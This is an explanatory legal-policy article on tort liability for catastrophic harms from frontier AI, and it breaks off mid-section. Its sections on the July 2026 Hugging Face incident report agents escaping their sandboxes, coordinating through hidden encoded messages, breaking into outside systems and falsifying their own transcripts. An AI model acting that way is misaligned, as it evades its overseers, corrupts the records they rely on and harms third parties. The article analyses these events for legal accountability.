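# Liability Regimes Proposed for Catastrophic Harms from Frontier AI

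## How tort liability works and what counts as a catastrophic AI harm

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages, even without a contract with the wrongdoer. Tort law covers car crashes, botched operations and exploding boilers, and by default it would also cover a disaster that began with an AI model. Lawyers, economists and legislators have proposed ways to clarify, extend or limit it for frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. They are concerned with the most extreme harms: mass deaths, crippled infrastructure, or losses that no company could pay for. The proposals differ on who should pay, for what harms and on what proof, and on whether the prospect of liability would make developers more careful.

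Tort law matters here partly because few other rules govern frontier AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the advance regulation of frontier models "anemic" and expects the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case, to govern the field until that changes. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in the earlier *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but they defend liability as a stopgap before regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. They write about American law, which in practice means fifty related bodies of state law.

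### One person's suit

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose one of those machines is in a hospital, whose systems fail during an operation, leaving the patient permanently disabled. She has never dealt with the developer. To recover money from it, she has to prove several things, each to the civil standard of "more likely than not".

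She starts with duty, which is easy for her to establish. Everyone owes reasonable care to people their activity foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage. The duty is narrower for other harms, such as emotional harm or purely financial loss, so a shop that only lost a day's sales when the worm took down its supplier would have a much weaker case than hers.

The plaintiff must next show breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the developer violated a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, courts will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. Ignoring the industry's own safety standards also counts heavily against a company. Courts usually regard compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care. Much of the evidence will be in the developer's test logs and internal messages, which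 the plaintiff's lawyers must obtain through the court.

To prove factual cause, the victim has to show that she would not have been hurt anyway. She must trace the worm to this developer's model, and then show that reasonable containment would have held it. Difficulty tracing the harm can prevent a victim from bringing a claim at all. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person who loses her bank login to a criminal using an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. There may also be other companies between the developer and the victim, such as a fine-tuner, which trains the model further for its own purposes.

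Even if a plaintiff proves that the defendant caused her injury, a court may find the cause too remote. Under the doctrine of proximate cause, courts generally refuse recovery for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen, and judges sometimes interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly according to whether liability seems fair. They have also limited liability for large-scale harms on the ground that it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". The patient could therefore have a weaker claim if the worm hurt ten thousand people than if it hurt only her.

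If the plaintiff's claim succeeds, she receives compensatory damages for her actual losses, including medical bills, care, lost earnings and pain. A court may also award punitive damages to punish or deter, but only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

Most likely, no court will decide these questions. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and those that don't can take years, occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment. A settlement spares the plaintiff the wait but produces no ruling, so other developers learn little about what reasonable care requires. There is little if any case law on the liability of general-purpose model developers for physical harm. Still, the prospect of long litigation itself puts pressure on companies.

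If the company has liability insurance, the insurer typically pays for the defence and for any settlement or judgment up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the company pays from its own assets, and once those run out, the remaining victims receive no compensation.

### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

The patient is suing for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer that took such care owes her nothing, however bad the result.

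Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add others. The patient would not have to prove breach but would still have to prove cause and damages.

Products liability is a special set of rules that makes sellers liable for injuries from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like tests that varies from state to state, despite its reputation for strictness. Whether software is a "product" remains unsettled, but the most common answer so far is that it isn't unless it is part of a physical object.

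These rules aim to compensate victims and deter harm. Compensation restores the injured person, as far as money can, to her position before the injury. Deterrence works by giving a company that expects to pay for harm a reason to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected saving is $5 million, so a developer that expects to bear the whole loss will buy the precaution. A developer that expects to pay only $1 billion of the loss, because many victims cannot prove causation or will settle for less than their losses, saves only $1 million in expectation and will not buy it.

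For mass deaths, deterrence matters more than compensation, since money can't help the dead. But Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though society depends on them to find those risks. A company that never tests its model for a dangerous capability has no test results that plaintiffs could use against it.

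### How a frontier model could cause mass harm

The route from model to disaster largely determines whom a victim can sue and what the victim has to prove.

Misuse is the most familiar route to catastrophic harm. A malicious user builds a weapon or attacks a network with help from the model, and could not have done it otherwise. The user is the obvious wrongdoer but is unlikely to be able to pay the damages. Victims can sue the developer over weak safeguards or careless evaluation, but the developer will answer that the user's crime was an intervening cause. Open-weight release, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it, makes misuse easier because users can remove the safeguards.

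A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In another of van der Merwe and colleagues' examples, a user tells a model to make money and the model breaks into bank accounts. There may be no human criminal to blame, so the main question is whether the developer should have foreseen this kind of malfunction. Loss of control is the more serious version, in which the model keeps acting outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop it.

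If a criminal group or foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the file of trained parameters, it could run the model with no usage policy and no monitoring. The developer's fault would lie in how it stored the file. Negligence law can cover this, since the duty of care applies to storing a system as well as releasing it. Products liability fits poorly because the company sold nothing to the thief.

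The last route is the company's own use of its models. Developers test models with the safeguards turned down and use them for research long before release, if they release them at all. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and weight storage among the activities at or beyond the limits of products liability. Like the patient, an outsider hurt this way bought nothing, agreed to no terms of service, and didn't know the model existed.

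### Where legislators draw the line

Tort law has no threshold for catastrophe, and a single injured person can sue. Legislators who want to impose special duties for extreme risks need to define a threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined "critical harm". SB 53, which the same governor signed a year later, defines "catastrophic risk". The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used "critical harm". The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

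| Measure | People | Money | What the model must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage | Enabled a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (mass casualties only); attacked critical infrastructure or given precise instructions for an attack; committed what would be a serious crime for a human, with limited oversight; or caused comparably grave harm |
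| SB 53 (California, in force) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Given expert-level help with such a weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft for a human, without meaningful oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user |
| RAISE Act (New York, as passed in June 2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage | Enabled such a weapon; or committed what would be a serious crime for a human, without meaningful human intervention |

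Meeting either the people or the money threshold is enough, except under the weapons part of SB 1047's definition. The last column excludes many harms. For example, a model that swung an election or slowly degraded public information would meet none of these definitions. Tort law also handles such harms poorly, because they rarely physically injure anyone or damage property.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie planning and reporting duties to these definitions and leave enforcement to the state attorney general, so an injured person still has to bring an ordinary tort suit for compensation. The dollar thresholds are also small relative to the industry's resources. The leading developers and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and the largest of them could pay a $1 billion judgment. This literature uses the term "uninsurable risks" for much larger harms that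 no damages award or insurance policy could cover.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case so far of a frontier developer losing control of its models and harming an outsider.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May, and one of them reached the internet through it on 26 May.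 An internal team saw signs of both in late May. When heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory on 4 July, the people who responded had not learned the significance of those signs. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board, with messages encoded in directory names, and had regained internet access. On 9 July one of them took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the open internet. On 11 and 12 July they used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers and gain administrator-level access to several clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By the time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on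 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and publicly identified itself the next day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours, but assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed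 mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The attack was pointless under either explanation, because OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for how a flag was obtained.

The most troubling finding for a future plaintiff is that the investigators' evidence was flawed, since a court would work from the same kind of record. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The investigators also relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material, and their data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity.

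The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, and a clean software supply chain. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. Nobody died, and no known loss comes near the sums in the table, although the agents did what SB 53 describes as evading their developer's control. Liability scholars would call this a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but showed a risk of far greater harm.

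Each company seems to have paid for its own clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and analysed more than 17,000 logged events on its own hardware. OpenAI used 3 million hours of GPU time on its investigation. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may simply have moved the computing power over from research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs and to commit $100 million of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. As of late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither and Delangue had not sued (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). California sued OpenAI over the incident in November (Boone, 2026, *California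 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Hugging Face would have an easier case than the hospital patient on some points. OpenAI has admitted that its models did it, which settles most of factual cause, and the signs its staff saw in May bear directly on breach. Damages would be harder because Hugging Face's losses were mainly staff time, forensic fees and rebuilding costs, and it would have to persuade a court that these amount to property damage rather than purely financial loss.

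## Negligence as the default rule

Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to frontier developers today. It covers any activity that foreseeably endangers other people, so no court or legislature has to extend it to AI first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* quotes the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". A court would first have to rule that developing a model is abnormally dangerous to apply strict liability, or that a model is a product to apply products liability.

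### How a court would decide breach

Jurors get little guidance on what counts as reasonable care. Under California's standard instruction, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers often argue the point by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Figures from Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency illustrate the negligence calculation. A developer faces a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The advanced programme costs $40 million more than the basic one and prevents a further $1 billion of expected harm. The comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and prevents another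 $800 million of expected harm, so on these figures a developer that stopped at the advanced programme was careless.

A court would have no figures for how far a safeguard lowers the chance of a mass-casualty attack, because nobody can measure it. The parties would instead argue about the developer's conduct. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and points to a published safety scorecard.

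Both sides would also compare the developer's precautions with those of its competitors. If the competitors isolate their test environments from the internet and the developer did not, a jury could easily find it careless. Matching the competitors would not necessarily protect the developer. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a federal appeals court held the owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few tugboat owners did.

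A plaintiff would probably include the developer's own safety framework among her first exhibits. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The RAISE Act requires written safety protocols. A developer whose framework lists autonomous cyberattacks as a risk will struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. If the developer skipped a step it had promised to take, the plaintiff can present the promise as the company's own view of what care required. She can also argue that the company violated SB 53, which could be nearly enough to establish breach if courts treat SB 53 like other safety statutes.

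Following its own framework would help a developer but would not guarantee a win, because a company can write a weak one. A plaintiff could challenge a weak framework by citing the legislature's finding, made in passing SB 53, that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Lawyers advising a developer still have a reason to keep its promises vague.

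### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI want something stricter than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it covers developers that products liability would not, such as those that have not sold a model or distributed it commercially. He imagines four such developers, each of which would still owe reasonable care. One stores its model's weights badly, so an insider steals them and kills many people. Another lends a model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff can be trusted. A third publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive, and the model persuades a teenager to harm himself. A fourth uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it reinforces a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. Judges sometimes make exceptions to the duty of care for crimes by third parties,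 but they are less likely to do so when someone steals a dangerous thing from the defendant. In 2008, for example, Florida's supreme court held that a holder of anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

He also argues that negligence lets a court count a model's benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. For example, a model might answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay every time someone used an answer to harm himself, it would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Similarly, publishing the weights of a model that finds software flaws may help more defenders than attackers, and a jury can consider both effects. Advocates of strict liability would rather have governments subsidise such benefits.

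Ramakrishnan concedes that courts may misjudge the balance between harms and benefits. This seems most likely after a catastrophe, when jurors would know of thousands of deaths but have only estimates of the benefits to everyone else.

### Harms for which the developer owes no duty

The duty of care is narrow for financial and emotional harm, so some victims have no claim however careless the developer was. Suppose a developer fails to test a sales agent, which then defrauds a stranger. A human swindler would be liable for deceit, but the victim cannot sue a model, and the developer generally has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and squawks market tips. The trader is not liable to people who lose money by following the tips. A child whom a chatbot has drawn into sexual conversation may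 also be unable to sue the developer for severe distress.

A broader duty would fix this but would extend liability too far. If developers had a general duty to avoid causing distress, users could sue when a company retired a chatbot they were attached to. If everyone had a duty to avoid enabling fraud, a programming teacher might be liable for a pupil who later committed fraud.

Ramakrishnan's narrower fix draws on criminal law and on intentional torts such as deceit and false imprisonment. A court would ask whether the model's conduct would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human had done it. If so, the developer had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid creating and releasing a model that behaves that way, even if the victim lost only money. The victim would still have to prove carelessness, causation and loss.

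He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who cheated them. He argues that a developer has a closer connection to its model than a bank has to an employee, because the developer made the model. But the court relied on what the bank knew or should have known about that particular employee, so a plaintiff suing a developer would want test results showing that the particular model tended to deceive.

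### Letting a jury infer fault

Proving breach may be too expensive for a victim with a valid claim, and a plaintiff who cannot afford it will settle for less. She needs experts to explain the developer's records, and many qualified people have worked for frontier developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, a plaintiff would need to show only that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The case would then go to the jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence of breach. The developer could still present its tests and safeguards, and the jury could rule in its favor. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

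Courts could again define a malfunction by asking whether the conduct would have been seriously unlawful if a human had done it. They could instead ask whether it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or outsiders, or the developer's own specific intentions for the model. The rule adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

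The comparison is weakest for loss of control. A falling barrel suggests carelessness because careful people know how to keep barrels from falling, but no developer knows how to guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone or break out of a test. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction usually means the developer either missed a serious risk it could have detected or knew of the risk and went ahead. This is plausible for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less certain for behaviour that no available test would have revealed. Even then, a jury could find it careless to release a model with such a large unexplained risk.

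### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

Another problem, raised by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, is proving causation. A plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused her injury, not just that the developer was careless and its model hurt her. Suppose a model gives physically harmful advice after its developer skipped some safety tests. The plaintiff must prove that the tests would have exposed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Since nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings, she may fail even if everyone agrees that the developer should have run the tests.

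Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Judges also tend to be more lenient on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages.

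This largely answers Weil's claim that plaintiffs cannot win, but they still could not be sure of winning, because *Zuchowicz* is unusually favorable to plaintiffs and other judges need not follow it. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to link the harm to a careless act.

### Whether a model is a product

Products liability would shift a jury's attention from the company's conduct to the model. Under one of California's tests for defective design, once a plaintiff proves that the design harmed her, the defendant is liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

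In the first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida held that it was and let the case proceed. The plaintiff was the mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view. Courts disagree about other software. A Missouri appeals court has called Lyft's ride-hailing app a product, while a California trial court has refused to call social media platforms products.

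Ramakrishnan is open to products liability as a supplement, but he thinks it directs jurors to the wrong questions. If a human reviewer overlooks a customer who is plainly planning an attack, nothing is wrong with the model's design. Some courts also judge a product by what its consumers expect. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people injured by a bomb made from a company's fertiliser, because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

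The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could recover for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. They could also recover for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, so ordinary negligence suits could continue.

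The bill addresses several of Ramakrishnan's objections. It defines "design" to include testing, auditing and unexpected behaviours, and "harm" to include financial and emotional injury. It also lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, much like his malfunction rule. But it judges defects as of the "time of sale or distribution", so its strict liability would apparently not cover stolen weights or a developer's internal use. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill is still in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

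### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California enacted a much smaller change with AB 316, which became law in October 2025 after the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The law does not create a duty or ease the plaintiff's burden of proof.

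### The July 2026 incident

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, its main difficulty would be establishing duty. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He concludes that tort law currently gives that company no remedy, so Hugging Face would have to present its rebuilding costs as property damage. It would not need to under Ramakrishnan's enriched duty, because a human who did what the model did would probably have violated the federal computer-crime statute.

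The evidence of breach is strong. Explaining the May warning signs to the people who rebuilt the package store in July would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. OpenAI responds in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) that every major AI lab faces the same problem. That might weaken an inference of fault based only on the agents' behaviour, but it does not explain why the May warnings were not passed on.

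To show causation, Hugging Face would argue that if OpenAI had acted on those warnings, it would have closed the route to the internet or stopped the tests. OpenAI could reply that such capable agents would have found another way out, but in a California court it could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence. Products liability would not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents internally. California's own suit alleges public nuisance and deception, as Boone reported, so it does not depend on a duty of care to Hugging Face.

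## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and some scholars want them to treat frontier AI the same way. A court could do so without a statute by ruling that training or releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity.

### From Rylands v. Fletcher to the Restatements

The doctrine comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through old mine shafts under the site and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. The courts reasoned that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk, at least if the use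 of the land is "non-natural".

Most American states adopted some version of this rule. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises state tort law in its Restatements, which courts often follow although they don't have to. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for the judge, rather than the jury, to weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. They are the degree of risk, the gravity of the likely harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Henson (2024) applies these factors to AI in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*.

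Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) has only two requirements for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An activity that fails either requirement is judged under negligence. Under both the Second and Third Restatements, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

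### Frontier AI under the six factors

| Factor | Training and releasing a frontier model | Favours strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Mass-casualty misuse and loss of control are credible, but nobody can measure how likely one release is to cause either | Somewhat |
| Gravity of the likely harm | An engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid could kill thousands | Yes |
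| Risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate | No known method guarantees that a model will resist misuse or stay under control | Yes |
| Uncommon activity | A few companies train the models, but a large share of the public uses them | Disputed |
| Unsuitable location | Moving a data centre to a remote site would not make an escaped model less dangerous | No |
| Dangers outweigh value to the community | Models already help with medicine, research and software | Probably not |

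A judge could rule either way on whether frontier AI qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Third Restatement of Torts drops the two factors that help plaintiffs least, the activity's location and its value to the community, but it also rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage.

Henson tests the factors on hospital software that selected patients for extra care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the software may qualify as abnormally dangerous, but for AI she would drop the common-usage and location factors and give weight to harms that nobody can foresee. AI's creators admit that they don't know what their systems can do, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove what a careful developer should have foreseen. Henson compares this with the early years of nuclear power and would pair strict liability with an insurance scheme like the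 one for nuclear power.

Her emphasis on unforeseeable harm fits poorly with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. A plaintiff would have to argue that the general danger was foreseeable even though the particular failure was not. As in a negligence suit, the plaintiff could cite the risks listed in the developer's safety framework.

Weil considers strict liability for frontier AI consistent with the reasons for the doctrine. He acknowledges that it would significantly extend existing law and that courts applying the current tests mechanically would probably not impose it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his academic article, he calls the change feasible but says that courts or legislatures would have to act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers legislation because developers respond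 to the liability they expect, and a statute could establish that expectation before the first disaster reaches a court.

### How much of an activity, and how carefully

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests and safeguards but not its decision to build and release a poorly understood system.

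Suppose that releasing a model now rather than in six months would earn its developer an extra $30 million. Even with every reasonable precaution, the early release adds a 1% chance of causing other people $5 billion in losses, which is an expected cost of $50 million. If negligence law considers only whether the developer took those precautions, the developer expects to pay nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50 million, so it waits.

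Weil also argues that only strict liability rewards developers for seeking new safety methods. Under negligence, a developer that has taken every established precaution gains little by inventing another, whereas under strict liability each further reduction in risk saves it money. But he concedes that developers would still do too little safety research, because competitors benefit from it without paying for it.

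Strict liability would also mean that courts need not decide what a careful developer would have done. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks negligence might require judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research. But Ramakrishnan suspects that when the evidence that the model caused the injury is weak, judges would quietly consider the developer's carelessness anyway, or dismiss more cases for lack of proof.

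Weil imagines a criminal who bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. He says OpenAI would probably escape negligence liability if it had done all the standard testing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. To hold OpenAI strictly liable instead, courts would have to extend the doctrine to software and also to financial loss, because the Third Restatement is concerned with physical harm.

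### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Weil's activity-level argument depends on negligence law doing little to govern the release itself. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, in which Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, Weil writes, a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

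Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have taken the precaution of not releasing the model. Releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can count as careless in itself, and courts have accepted similar claims. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if a club cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

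Ramakrishnan thinks that when judges refuse to question an activity, it is largely because social norms accept it. People accept that drivers sometimes take the scenic route, but they don't similarly accept the release of a model that might do great harm in ways nobody can predict. Standard jury instructions also don't distinguish between care levels and activity levels. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended a suit over dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and he thinks that defence would invite punitive damages. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

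He is right that negligence law can cover a decision to release a model, but the standard in *Lance* is hard to meet. It requires a product too harmful for anyone to use, and a frontier model with millions of satisfied users does not fit that description. Under the Third Restatement, a court may also rule out any duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. Weil's argument therefore still applies to a model that is useful to most people and carries a small chance of catastrophe, which may describe the models that worry him most.

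### Sellers and common usage

Courts have usually applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case about a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court said that the danger must be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. By that logic, a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a model's help is the one engaged in the dangerous activity, and the developer only supplied a tool.

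This objection is strongest for open-weight release, where the developer hands over the model and loses control of it. A company that offers a model online runs it on computers the company owns or rents, and can refuse a request or suspend a user. That makes the company more like a contractor hired to do the blasting than a shop that sells dynamite. If a model escapes during internal testing, the developer has sold nothing and is itself the user.

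Weil also distinguishes AI from guns on the ground that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. He attributes gun makers' protection from liability to politics, citing the 2005 federal statute that shields them. But the Oregon ruling came twenty years before that statute, so courts evidently had their own reasons for not holding sellers liable.

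Ramakrishnan expects common usage to become a bigger obstacle as more companies learn to build dangerous models. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months.

Advocates can reply that a widespread activity may still be uncommon in the legal sense. According to the Second Restatement's commentary, using explosives is not in common usage, even though construction depends on it, because comparatively few people do it. Frontier developers would also be comparatively few, even if there were dozens. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity and gas supply as common even where one company provides them, because the wires and pipes reach most homes. A chatbot that reaches many people resembles electricity supply, while training a model or testing it internally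 is closer to blasting. Strict liability may therefore be easier to defend for a developer's internal work than for its public products.

### Which capabilities count

Holding developers strictly liable for every harm their models helped to cause would produce absurd results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. In another of his examples, a university obtains a model's weights, carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable in either case unless the developer itself was at fault. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise warns against imposing strict liability for all AI harms, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) recommends different rules for different harms and uses.

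Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. The ability to design a new pathogen would count, unlike the ability to send email efficiently, but cases in between are harder to classify. If the ability to attack infrastructure without human help is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is too, and then the ability to find them in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that these abilities differ only in how much harm they are likely to do, which a court can already consider under negligence.

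Legislators can avoid some of the difficulty of classifying a model's capabilities by tying strict liability to specific harms instead. A court can more easily tell that someone released a nerve agent than determine what a model is capable of. In a statement to the U.S. Senate, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also suggested that Congress consider it for malicious use of stolen or openly published model weights. Even when the law defines the harm, the parties may still disagree about how much the model contributed to it.

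### Benefits to outsiders and the subsidy cure

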